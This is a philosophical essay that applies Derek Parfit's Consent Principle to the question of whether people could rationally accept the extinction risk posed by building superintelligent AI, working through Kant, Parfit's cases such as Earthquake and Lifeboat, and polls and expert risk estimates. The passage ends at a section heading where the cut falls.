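# Parfit's Consent Principle and the Risk of Extinction from AI

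## The question: could people agree to being put at risk by AI?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some of the people working on it say it might kill everyone, and many of them also expect it to cure diseases and end poverty if all goes well. The danger would fall on more than eight billion people, and the developers have asked almost none of them whether they accept it. Moral philosophers have long argued about when one person may expose another to harm, and what difference it makes if the other person agreed, would agree, or would have good reason to agree.

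The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), drawing on Kant, held that we act wrongly if we do something to a person that she could not rationally agree to. He called this claim the Consent Principle. He did not devise it for AI, but if we apply it to AI, the moral question becomes whether the people whose lives are at stake could rationally agree to the gamble.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a powerful AI system to a taxi ride. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then lists how the AI case differs. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers,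 whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks these differences strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. But his argument about the stakes is too quick. The passenger would gain only a trivial five minutes, whereas AI might cure most diseases, so the passenger's easy refusal does not carry over to AI without further argument.

### The claimed risks and benefits

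Several well-placed people regard extinction as a serious possibility. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping its systems in line with human values, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but this covers any catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including those that people cause by misusing AI. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some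 researchers* reports that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction the most likely outcome. It also includes two sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily get a lethal virus made. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the computing professor Hussein Abbass calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific", and other critics suspect that companies about to sell shares gain from making their products sound powerful. As for the benefits, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists cures for diseases, the repair of environmental damage, an end to poverty, and knowledge and creativity beyond present limits.

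The moral question arises as long as the risk is more than negligible, and does not depend on any one of these numbers. Häggström would not object to a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. He says he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street.

### Kant's remark and Parfit's two texts

Parfit starts from Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* quotes as the demand to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". In Kant's example of a lying promise, someone borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he will not. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this way of treating him.

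Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, two prominent interpreters of Kant, take him to mean that the lender cannot possibly agree because he does not know what is going on and so has no chance to. Parfit (2004) offers another reading in *What We Could Rationally Will*. People who say "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal" have usually had a chance to consent. They mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse, so strong that accepting would be irrational for anyone who knew the facts.

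That text began as the Tanner Lectures that Parfit gave at Berkeley in November 2002. He developed the ideas at much greater length in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes came out in 2011 and whose third followed in 2017. The eighth chapter of the first volume is about consent, and *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011) points out that it opens as the earlier drafts did, with the Formula of Humanity and the lying promise. The chapter also makes clear that by consent Parfit means the attitude of someone who would let the act go ahead if the decision were hers. As *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) explains, this is different from saying yes, which a person might do for strategic reasons.

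In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) ranked the response to threats to humanity's survival above every other present concern, because people who survive the next few centuries might spread through the galaxy and achieve goods that nobody can yet imagine. Someone who cares above all about survival has a reason to refuse a dangerous technology, but also a reason to want it if it would remove other dangers, so this ranking alone does not imply a verdict on AI.

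### Three questions about consent

The complaint that nobody asked people for their consent conflates three questions: whether they did consent, whether they would consent if asked, and whether they could rationally consent.

Almost no one has actually consented to being put at risk by AI. Korsgaard and O'Neill read Kant as holding that it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how others treat them, and by that standard AI developers have already acted wrongly. Parfit thinks the standard is clearly false, because a publisher's adviser may recommend against a book without the author's consent, and a man may marry a woman without the consent of a friend who also loves her. The standard also faces a difficulty with risks to the whole world, since when an act seriously affects many people, at most one of them can have the final choice about it.

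Häggström reaches the same obstacle from medical ethics. Doctors need a patient's informed consent. If that rule were extended to large engineering projects, everyone affected by a project would have a veto, and there would be no large projects. If the rule were weakened, some people would have to live with a project they never accepted, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" would then no longer fit. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. In August 2025 he saw no sign of this.

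Whether people *would* agree is a separate question. Surgeons rightly operate on an unconscious patient who would agree if she could. For AI, the nearest thing to evidence of what people would say comes from polls of Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a more relevant poll by Quinnipiac University, in which 73% of respondents were worried that future AI might threaten human survival. For powerful systems, 30% wanted a pause until someone could assess their safety, 47% wanted slower development for the same purpose, 14% wanted the current pace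 and 5% wanted a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people wanted to slow AI without stopping it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies' building superintelligent AI.

These answers suggest, but do not show, that most Americans would turn down the present bargain. Respondents were asked about the pace of AI development, not whether they would accept a specific chance of death in return for a specific benefit. Most of the people at risk are also not Americans. Some people would accept a considerable risk. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development over a risk of extinction below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats.

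Parfit thinks an act can be permissible even if someone it affects clearly refuses to consent. Suppose that you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and that rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You might well refuse to give up your leg, but the rescuers would still do nothing wrong in saving Black.

Parfit's test therefore concerns only whether people *could rationally* consent. In the wreckage you could. You would have reason enough to let the leg go so that Black survives, even if you would also have reason enough to keep it. So people may refuse what they could rationally accept, and the reverse happens too. A voter who welcomes superintelligence because she has never heard that it might kill her would say yes if someone asked, and her answer would reveal little about what she has reason to accept, since Parfit asks what people could rationally choose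 if they knew all the relevant facts. (The assumption is an awkward one here, because the relevant facts seem to include a probability that nobody knows.)

Parfit grants that actual consent often matters morally. His clearest case is sex, because agreement changes the nature of the act. But he claims that when an act affects several people whose interests conflict, no one could reliably meet a standard of actual or would-be consent, though they might be able to meet one of rational consent.

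### Reasons, outcomes and constraints

Whether someone could rationally consent depends on her reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing or wanting something. If walnuts would kill you, that is a reason not to eat them, even if only your doctor knows it. You have sufficient reason for a choice when your reasons to do otherwise do not outweigh your reasons for it. You may have sufficient reason for each of two opposed choices, as with the leg.

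Philosophers also disagree about how much the rightness of an act depends on its results. A slightly extended version of one of Parfit's examples introduces the main positions. A poor woman finds a rich man's wallet, full of banknotes, and gives it to you.

- **Act consequentialism** is the view that an act is right just when it makes things go best. The money would do more good in the woman's hands, so you should tell her to keep it.
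- **Rule consequentialism** is the view that an act is right just when it is allowed by the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. If everyone felt free to keep what the rich lose, nobody's property might be safe, and in that case you should return the wallet.
- **Deontology** is the view that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. The wallet belongs to the man who lost it, and you should return it for that reason alone.

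Parfit calls an outcome "best" if it is the one everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, in which everyone counts equally. The best outcome is not always the one with the greatest total benefit, because a fairer distribution can also make an outcome better.

Since nobody knows beforehand how things will go, consequentialists usually rank risky acts by their expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £50 has an expected value of 50 pence. In the taxi, with four people aboard, jumping the bridge costs 0.04 lives on average and saves five minutes. Häggström does the same sum for an AI model that has one chance in a million of killing everyone:

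8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths on average.

The average loss rises to ten billion lives if we also count the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might yet live on Earth, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström does not base a prohibition on such calculations alone, because decision theorists dispute whether one may multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. That worry largely disappears when the risk is 10%. But the calculation must also include a figure for the benefits, and if that figure is large enough, the calculation favors the gamble.

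Many people appeal to consent to block a result like that. Whether the appeal can succeed depends on the *deontological force* of the test they use, which is its power to forbid some acts even when they would make things go best. For example, "Never keep a lost wallet without the owner's permission" has this force, while "Never keep a lost wallet unless that would make things go best" has none, even though it is also phrased as a restriction. A rule that gave every person a veto over dangerous technology would have a great deal of deontological force, since a single refusal could stop a project that benefited everyone else. The Consent Principle resembles the veto in that it considers each person separately and doesn't add up gains and losses across people. But it may have much less force, because people can rationally consent to many things that they would in fact refuse, and Parfit himself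 believed that an act consequentialist could accept the principle. If he was right, showing that building superintelligence would make things go best would also show that the Consent Principle permits it.

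## What Parfit's Consent Principle says

### The wording

In his 2002 lectures, Parfit called his claim the Rational Consent Principle and stated it in the plural: we act wrongly if we treat people in ways to which they "cannot, or could not, rationally consent". In *On What Matters*, he shortened the name to the Consent Principle and worded it in the singular. Anders Hansson (2019), in *Parfits medgivandeprincip*, quotes this version in Swedish: it is wrong to treat someone in ways to which that person cannot rationally consent. The singular makes it plainer that one person's decisive reason to refuse is enough to make an act wrong, however many others would agree. Parfit had already applied the principle this way in the lectures.

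A longer version comes from the draft that circulated before the book appeared. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* (2011) quotes it as requiring consent "in the act-affecting sense", on the supposition that the people concerned knew the relevant facts and that we gave them "the power to choose how we treat them". Parfit had already assumed such knowledge in the 2002 lectures, in a remark about usage, and later made it part of the principle itself, so the commentary is not quite right to describe the demand for knowledge as new to this draft. Parfit also uses "treating" broadly enough to include breaking a promise to someone who has died, so the test can apply to people who will never be able to answer.

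Someone consents to an act in the "act-affecting" sense if she would let it go ahead were the choice hers. Parfit contrasts this with consent in the declarative sense, which you give by saying yes and refuse by protesting, whether or not your words make any difference. An airline passenger who shouts that the pilot must turn back has refused in the declarative sense, even though the plane flies on. Act-affecting consent doesn't require the person to actually have the choice. This is a great advantage when an act affects several people, because we can imagine each of them in turn having the final say.

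*The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* quotes the eighth chapter, where Parfit states the principle in terms of reasons. An act is wrong if the people it is done to would not have sufficient reasons to consent to it. They need not have more reason to accept the act than to refuse it. Anders Hansson explains that an act is wrong because someone has decisive reasons to refuse it.

### The two principles Parfit rejects

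Parfit reaches this principle by taking apart an argument that he finds in Korsgaard and O'Neill. Korsgaard holds that people can agree to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. O'Neill writes that coercion and deception rule out genuine consent "in principle". Parfit sets out the argument that these remarks suggest:

1. It is wrong to treat people in any way to which they cannot possibly consent.
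2. People cannot possibly consent to being coerced or deceived.
3. Therefore coercion and deception are always wrong.

The first premise needs revising, since it implies that surgery on an unconscious patient is wrong. Parfit suggests that Korsgaard might limit it to acts whose nature makes consent impossible. That would exclude surgery, since a patient who is awake could consent to it, but it would still seem to include deception, since no one can deceive you if you know that she is trying to.

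Parfit replies with a case called *Deadly Knowledge*. You ask an acquaintance whether Grey committed a certain murder. She knows that he did. She also knows that unless she lies, you will come to believe it and be unable to hide your belief from Grey, who will then murder you to protect himself. If she told you the truth, you could reasonably complain that she should have lied. It would be no defence that she could not have deceived you with your consent. Parfit calls this obstacle "merely technical". If you could forget things at will, you could agree to the lie, forget the conversation and then believe what she told you. Your lack of this ability can hardly make it wrong for her to save your life. He thinks the lie is as innocent as the ones people tell to keep a party a surprise.

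Parfit treats coercion in the same way. Before anaesthetics, patients agreed in advance that others should hold them down during surgery. Most of us would vote for laws that force everyone, ourselves included, to pay taxes.

These cases show that deception and coercion are not wrong simply because nobody can consent to them. But they do little to undermine the more modest claim that people ought to have a say in what others do to them, and *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* remarks that Korsgaard and O'Neill have reason to complain about how briefly Parfit deals with them. Parfit does go on to consider two forms of this claim. The **Choice-Giving Principle**, his name for what he takes Korsgaard and O'Neill to find in Kant, is that it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. If we cannot reach someone, we neither give her this opportunity nor deny it to her, so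 the principle would, oddly, let us do things to her that we know she would refuse. The **Veto Principle** rules this out, because it makes it wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not consent if they had the opportunity.

Parfit's *Earthquake* case, in which rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg from collapsing wreckage, is a counterexample to both the Choice-Giving Principle and the Veto Principle. If the rescuers save Black without asking you, they deny you the opportunity to choose, so they act wrongly by the Choice-Giving Principle. If they ask you and you refuse to lose your leg, the Veto Principle implies that saving Black is wrong. But it also implies that saving your leg is wrong, because Black would not consent to that, and that saving neither is wrong, because neither of you would consent to that. Every option is then wrong, even though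 the rescuers should clearly save Black. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent* (2011) notes that Korsgaard's and O'Neill's approach suits situations with two parties but fails when there are many, and Parfit says that most important cases involve many.

### Whether Kant meant this

Parfit offers the Consent Principle as a reading of Kant, and he has some evidence for it. He admits that the lying promise favours his opponents, since the lender does not know how the borrower is treating him. But Kant goes on to mention attacks on people's freedom and property, and the victim of a robbery usually knows exactly what is happening to her. Kant also writes that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the borrower's act, which Parfit takes to mean that the lender cannot share the borrower's aim. If Kant had wanted us simply to let other people choose, we would have no need to ask whether they could share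 our aims. (Sharing an aim is not enough for consent, in any case. You might be willing to give a poor man what he steals from you, and still be unable to consent rationally to his forcing you to hand it over.)

Other readers of Kant are unpersuaded. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* points out that Kant illustrates the Formula of Humanity with four examples and mentions consent in only one of them. Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, objects to Parfit's claim that, for Kant, we treat people as ends if we deliberately treat them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. According to Kahn, Kant says that someone who cannot consent to an act cannot share its end, but Parfit needs the converse, that someone who can consent can share the end. Kahn allows that Parfit might concede the point without much regret, because Parfit's main purpose was not to interpret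 Kant.

### What people have reason to choose

The rescuers in *Earthquake* avoid the Veto Principle's difficulty only if you could rationally agree to lose your leg. Whether you could depends on what reasons people have, so Parfit needs a particular theory of reasons.

A common view, which Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, is that we always have most reason to do what would be best for ourselves. If this is true, you could not rationally consent to losing your leg, and Black could not rationally consent to losing her life. Whatever the rescuers did, they would be treating someone in a way to which that person could not rationally consent, so the Consent Principle would fail in the same way as the Veto Principle.

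Another common view is that our reasons come from our present desires or aims. On this view, if you would rather keep your leg than have a stranger survive, you again could not rationally consent to losing it. You could consent if you cared a great deal about strangers. But then whether the rescuers may save Black would depend on how kind you are, and surely it doesn't.

Parfit believes that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving or doing, not from either of these sources. The badness of pain gives you a reason to want your own pain to end, and it would do so even if you lacked that desire. Other people's pain gives you reasons too. Parfit calls his theory a *wide value-based view*. It is wide because it includes several kinds of reason. You have personal reasons to protect yourself and the people close to you, and impartial reasons to care about everyone equally. Often there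 is no precise truth about which are stronger, and you could then rationally act on either kind. Anders Hansson reports that Parfit even thinks you could rationally give a stranger's well-being more weight than your own.

The table shows what each theory implies about *Earthquake*. It includes another theory that Parfit mentions, on which we always have most reason to do whatever would benefit people most.

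| Where reasons come from | What you could rationally choose | What Black could rationally choose | Acts that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own well-being | Saving your leg | Saving her life | None |
| One's own desires, if you and Black each care most about yourselves | Saving your leg | Saving her life | None |
| The total benefit to people | Saving Black's life | Saving her life | Saving Black's life |
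| Personal and impartial reasons (Parfit's view) | Either | Saving her life | Saving Black's life |

Parfit's view gives the right answer because you could rationally accept your loss, since dying is much worse than losing a leg, but Black, if she is young and can expect a good life, could not rationally accept death so that you keep your leg. Neither her personal nor her impartial reasons favour it. A wide view therefore counts some sacrifices as irrational, and it counts some refusals as irrational too. In *On What Matters* Parfit says that you could have sufficient reason to save yourself from injury rather than save a distant stranger's life, whether you would lose one finger or both legs, but that at some point the injury becomes too slight. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, set no such limit, because he thought that we always have sufficient reason to do what would be best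 for ourselves.

*Earthquake* does not by itself establish Parfit's theory, as the third row of the table shows. On the theory that only the total benefit matters, the Consent Principle would also imply that the rescuers should save Black. Parfit's objection to that theory must be that it would not be irrational for you to keep your leg. That is plausible, but the Consent Principle does not require it.

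The principle's dependence on a theory of reasons is a weakness, as Parfit openly acknowledges. Economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of preferences, and anyone who agrees with them must, he says, reject the Consent Principle. In the lectures he gives only a short argument against them. If all reasons came from desires, we could have no reason to want anything for its own sake, and so no such reason to want ourselves or others not to suffer. Many who accept this conclusion are naturalists, who think that there are no irreducibly normative truths. Parfit believes they are mistaken, but asks them to suppose for now that there are such truths. He thinks the desire theory seems so natural because what people want is usually worth having, and going without it is often distressing. As a result, it and Parfit's own theory mostly agree about what we have reason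 to do, but they disagree in cases like *Earthquake*, where it matters a great deal which is true.

### What it means to pass or fail

According to the Consent Principle, an act is wrong if it treats anyone in a way to which she could not rationally consent. It follows that if an act is right, everyone whom it affects could rationally consent to it. But an act to which everyone could rationally consent may still be wrong for some other reason. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)*, Parfit's examples of acts that might be wrong in this way include voluntary euthanasia, cruelty to animals and perhaps suicide. Cruelty to animals is the clearest example, since someone could torment a stray dog without treating any person in a way that she had reason to refuse.

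The principle's implications for a choice depend on how many of the available acts pass its test. In *Earthquake* only one act passes, and since the rescuers can surely do something right, they ought to do that act. When several acts pass, the principle does not settle which to choose. When none passes, it implies that every option is wrong, and Parfit counts this against any theory of reasons that leads to it in ordinary cases. If even one person could not rationally consent to the risk from superintelligence, then building it would be wrong. If everyone could consent, building it might still be wrong on other grounds. But a decision *not* to build it also affects people, including some whom it might have cured, so that decision must pass the same test.

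Parfit doubts that failing the test always makes an act wrong. Suppose that in *Earthquake* there are no rescuers, and you can save either your own leg or Black's life. Black could not rationally choose to die so that you keep your leg. So perhaps she could not rationally consent to your choosing this, at least if we set aside any moral reasons she might have. The principle would then require you to sacrifice your leg. If the leg were your child's, the principle might require you to let your child lose it to save a stranger. Parfit says we may find both conclusions hard to believe, although nobody doubts that a rescuer with nothing to lose should save Black.

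In the lectures he considers weakening the principle to deal with such cases. On the weaker version, the fact that someone could not rationally consent to an act "counts strongly against" it, but other considerations may outweigh this. A parent's special duty to her child might do so, and there may be limits to what anyone must give up for the good of others. In the 2011 book he considers exempting us from burdens that are too great, and *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* says that he does not explain clearly enough what "too great" means. Either change makes the principle easier to believe but less decisive. Someone who showed that a person could not rationally consent to a dangerous technology would still have to show that nothing outweighed this.

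### Whether the test only repeats our moral beliefs

One might naturally suspect that people will use the test to confirm what they already believe. They will say that everyone could rationally consent to an act if they think it is right, and that someone could not if they think it is wrong. If that were so, the Consent Principle would be trivial and could not help anyone decide what to do.

Voluntary euthanasia shows how an argument from the Consent Principle can assume its own conclusion. Suppose a patient in great pain asks her doctor to end her life. Someone who thinks this wrong might argue that the act's wrongness gives the patient a decisive reason to refuse, so she could not rationally consent, and the act is therefore wrong by the Consent Principle.

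Parfit blocks this argument by *bracketing*. When we ask what people could rationally choose, we set aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong and consider only their other reasons. In the example, these include how bad the pain is, what the patient could still do with the time she has left, and how her death would affect her family. If these facts give her sufficient reason to choose death, the doctor's act passes the test. An opponent of euthanasia may still think the act is wrong, but cannot explain why by saying that the patient could not rationally consent. Unselfish reasons still count under bracketing. Your concern for Black's life is a reason to give up your leg whether or not you believe you have a duty to.

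According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (II)* (2011), one of Parfit's intermediate drafts, *Climbing the Mountain*, built into the principle the idea that we cannot consent to what we have other reasons to find wrong. Taken literally, this would make the principle circular again. It would also imply that people could never consent to a wrong act, but according to the same commentary, Parfit accepts in the draft that they sometimes could. Either the draft or the summary seems to be mistaken, and bracketing is the better view.

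Parfit adds that beliefs about rationality and beliefs about morality can conflict. Many people think it worse to kill one person as a means of saving five than to kill her as a side effect of saving them. But the victim has no reason to prefer one of these deaths to the other, so if she could rationally consent to one, she could rationally consent to both. The Consent Principle therefore does not support the moral distinction. The principle is not trivial, because it can conflict with the moral beliefs of the people who apply it. Parfit thinks that if it fits enough of our other beliefs, we could let it guide us in revising some of them and extending others.

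This reply seems to answer the charge of triviality, but it does not show that judgements about rational consent are free of moral influence in difficult cases. Someone who admires self-sacrifice may be more inclined to think that you have sufficient reason to give up your leg, and she may keep this bias even when she sets aside her explicit moral beliefs.

### Whether the test adds anything

Another objection is that even if the principle gives correct answers, we don't need it. A robbery is wrong because the robber frightens his victim and takes what belongs to her. These facts also give her decisive reason to refuse. Her inability to consent rationally is then a by-product of what makes the robbery wrong, and mentioning it adds nothing to the explanation.

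*Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* reports Parfit's view that a moral principle may have either of two aims. It may provide a reliable criterion by picking out wrong acts, or it may explain by describing one of the things that make them wrong. A smoke alarm, for example, is a reliable criterion of fire but does not explain why the house is burning. Parfit claims that the Consent Principle both picks out wrong acts and helps explain why they are wrong.

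He tests this claim on an imagined act utilitarian, an act consequentialist who thinks that the right act is the one that benefits people most. She believes that everyone could rationally consent to all and only those acts. Parfit thinks the Consent Principle could still be useful to her, even though she already knows which acts she thinks right. If her belief about consent were true, he says, it would give us "a further reason" to think these acts morally required, and a further reason to do them.

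The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* that this risks counting the same reason twice. Suppose that what makes acts permissible is that they benefit people most, and that everyone could rationally consent to all and only the permissible acts. Everyone could then rationally consent to all and only the acts that benefit people most. But this gives us no additional reason to do them, just as a fire alarm gives you no reason to leave the house beyond the fire itself. The benefit is the reason, and the possibility of consent is a sign of it. To show that consent adds a reason, Parfit would have to argue that acts are wrong at least partly because people could not rationally consent to them. Chappell thinks this position is defensible, and takes it to be the basic idea of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, but he finds no defence of it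 in Parfit's chapter. When a reader suggested that respect for persons might supply the missing reason, Chappell agreed that one could reasonably argue this, and said he was puzzled that Parfit did not.

Bracketing partly answers the critic. Because we leave wrongness out when we ask what people could rationally choose, the result does not simply follow from a prior verdict about what is permissible. But it still follows from ordinary facts, such as the fact that Black would die and you would lose a leg, and the critic can say that these facts are enough to explain why the rescuers should save Black.

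Parfit's best reply is probably that such facts do not settle how we should weigh one person's loss against another's. An act utilitarian adds the losses together, whereas under the Consent Principle we ask whether each person could rationally accept what would happen to her. If wrongness depends partly on whether she could, the principle explains something that a list of the losses would not. How far its conclusions differ from the utilitarian's depends on how much a person could rationally accept for the sake of others, and Parfit thinks she could accept even her own death.

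## Why the principle permits whatever would make things go best

In *Earthquake*, the most anyone could rationally be asked to give up is a leg. Parfit also discusses three cases in which the person who loses out would die.

- **Lifeboat.** White is alone on one rock and five people are on another. The tide will soon cover both, and you have time to take your lifeboat to only one of them.
- **Tunnel.** A runaway train is heading for a tunnel, where it would kill the five. You can switch the points and send it into another tunnel, but White is in that one.
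- **Bridge.** The train is heading for the five and there is no other tunnel. White is standing on a bridge above the track. By remote control you can open a trap-door under her, so that she falls in front of the train and sets off its automatic brake.

The six people are all about the same age, and none of them is to blame for the danger. If you save the five, White dies. In *Lifeboat* you fail to save her, in *Tunnel* you kill her as a side effect, and in *Bridge* you kill her as a means of stopping the train. Almost everyone thinks you may save the five in *Lifeboat*, or even that you should. Most people also think you may switch the points in *Tunnel* but may not open the trap-door in *Bridge*. Others reject this distinction and think you ought to save as many people as possible in all three cases.

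The Consent Principle does not support the distinction either. Suppose that in *Lifeboat* the choice were White's. She could rationally bring the boat to herself, but she could also rationally send it to the five, because five deaths are impartially much worse than one and this gives her sufficient reason to save them. So she could rationally consent to your leaving her. In *Tunnel* she would be killed by a train instead of the sea, which is no worse for her. If she could rationally switch the points herself, she could rationally consent to your switching them. In *Bridge* she could rationally jump, and she has no reason to mind whether she dies as a side effect or as a means. Parfit remarks that, if anything, she should prefer to die as a means, since her death would then at least do some good. The principle therefore permits you to save the five in all three cases.

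The principle permits this even if White shouts from the bridge that you must leave the controls alone. Parfit credits the philosopher Ingmar Persson with the objection that she could not rationally consent to being killed against her will, since nobody can rationally agree to something and refuse it at the same time. Parfit replies that we should ask what people could rationally have agreed to in advance, on terms that did not let them change their minds. People could seldom rationally agree to sex on such terms, because their willingness at the time greatly affects what the act is. But you could rationally agree to lose your leg this way, because a later change of mind would not make the loss much worse. Death seems more like losing a leg, although it must be worse to die terrified and protesting than to die willingly.

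### From one death to every sacrifice

Parfit generalises from these cases in a very short argument:

1. If treating people in some way would make things go best, all of them could rationally agree to it.
2. Therefore the Consent Principle never implies that such acts are wrong.

The conclusion follows because the principle condemns an act only if someone could not rationally consent to it. The premise is the controversial part, and Parfit supports it with *Lifeboat*. If people could rationally accept being left to die when that would make things go best, they could surely accept lesser burdens for the same reason. He concludes that an act consequentialist could accept the Consent Principle.

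This conclusion is surprising for a principle taken from Kant. Kahn objects in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that Parfit makes rational consent depend on benefits and burdens, and that Kant never argues in this way. Kant even suggests that the world might go better if everyone were selfish, so long as people did not also cheat, yet he still insists on a duty of benevolence. Parfit agrees that Kant was not a consequentialist, but says he is asking what Kant's principles imply, whatever Kant believed. Still, Kahn's objection shows how much the conclusion depends on Parfit's theory of reasons. A Kantian with a different account of rationality could accept the principle exactly as worded and reject the conclusion.

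The premise is also narrower than it may look, because the "best" outcome need not be the one with the greatest total benefit. Suppose a dam would flood a poor farmer's land and make a thousand comfortable people slightly richer, and their total gain would exceed his loss. A utilitarian would build it. But everyone may have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to people who are worse off. Parfit says that in such a case we may believe both that the loser could not rationally consent and that the act would make things go worse. If so, the case is not a counterexample to the premise, and a consequentialist can oppose the dam.

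Fairness does not rule out every large sacrifice, however. Parfit imagines we must allocate scarce medical resources. Green could live to 26 instead of 25, but only if a thousand other people die at 30 instead of living to 80. Parfit thinks that we may give Green some priority because she is the worst off, but that it would be wrong to give her the extra year.

### Whether people could always accept the best outcome

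*Lifeboat* supports the premise only for burdens no worse than death, and only when the benefits to others are large. To cover every case, Parfit needs a claim he makes later in the lectures: "We always have sufficient reason to make the choice that is impartially best." He thinks, for example, that you would have sufficient reason to give up your life to save two strangers.

Parfit's theory of reasons does not obviously support the word "always". On that theory, we can compare personal and impartial reasons only roughly, so we *often* have sufficient reason to act on either. He also holds that impartial reasons are sometimes decisive, and rejects Sidgwick's view that we may always rationally do what is best for ourselves. In the lectures, he gives no general explanation of why personal reasons can never be decisive too. He points out that his later argument about moral principles would work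 with a much weaker claim, but the short argument about acts would not.

The claim is plausible when the net gain is small. Suppose White has 40 years left to live and the only person on the other rock, a stranger, has 41. Other things being equal, it is slightly better if the stranger survives. White would give up 40 years for a net gain of one year, but it does not seem irrational for her to send the boat to someone who has just as much to lose. Parfit says people could sometimes rationally accept less than an equal share so that a stranger gets more, and he calls such choices "generous and fine".

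Many tiny benefits raise more of a problem. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, considers doctors who can give either twenty more years of life to one person or five more years to each of a thousand others. He argues against Scanlon that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one, because their number matters. Together they would gain 5,000 years, and each would gain a good deal. If the doctors could instead give eleven million people one extra minute each, the total would again be larger than twenty years, at almost 21. But it is hard to see what reason the one person would have to give up twenty years so that each of these strangers could have another minute.

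Parfit could deny that the best outcome is for eleven million people to have a minute each. Even from an impartial point of view, we may have more reason to want one person to have twenty years. But he could not dismiss the minutes merely because they are small. Anders Hansson recalls that Parfit argued in his earlier book, *Reasons and Persons*, that acts may be wrong because of effects that nobody notices, and that he later applied this idea to climate change. Each car journey makes almost no difference to the climate, but many together cause floods and droughts that kill people. Eleven million separate minutes, by contrast, never add up to a large benefit for anyone. Parfit can therefore take small effects seriously without preferring the minutes. Strict utilitarians cannot, because they think only the total matters. They must say either that the patient could rationally give up her twenty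 years or that the Consent Principle sometimes condemns acts they think are right.

The hardest cases for Parfit involve people we love. Suppose that White's small daughter is with her on the rock. It would still be best to save the five, since five deaths are worse than two. Parfit thinks we could rationally save someone we love rather than two strangers, so he would agree that White could rationally save her daughter. But his premise requires that she could also rationally let her daughter die with her. Many parents would think they had no adequate reason to let their child drown to save five strangers, even if they set aside any belief that this would be wrong. Parfit does discuss someone who would die young along with the people she loves, but in that example her sacrifice would save millions.

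If these parents are right, that is worse for the Consent Principle than for consequentialism. Saving the five would be wrong, because White could not rationally consent to it. Saving White and her daughter would presumably be wrong too, because the five could not rationally consent to that. Every option would then be wrong, the same problem that led Parfit to reject the Veto Principle. People who already accept the Consent Principle therefore have a motive for believing that White could rationally let her daughter die, but this is no reason for anyone else to believe it.

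Torture is another burden that may be worse than death. Anders Hansson thinks the Consent Principle stops Parfit's consequentialism from allowing torture, because anyone who faced it would have decisive personal reasons to object. He may be right about those reasons, since White's ability to accept death does not show that she could accept torture. But he also reports Parfit's view that nobody has decisive personal reasons to reject the moral principles that would make things go best. If Parfit would say the same about acts, as his short argument suggests, then torture violates the Consent Principle only when it would not make things go best.

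The premise is therefore plausible when people would give up their own lives to save several others, but much less plausible when they would lose someone they love more than themselves.

### When the principle requires a killing

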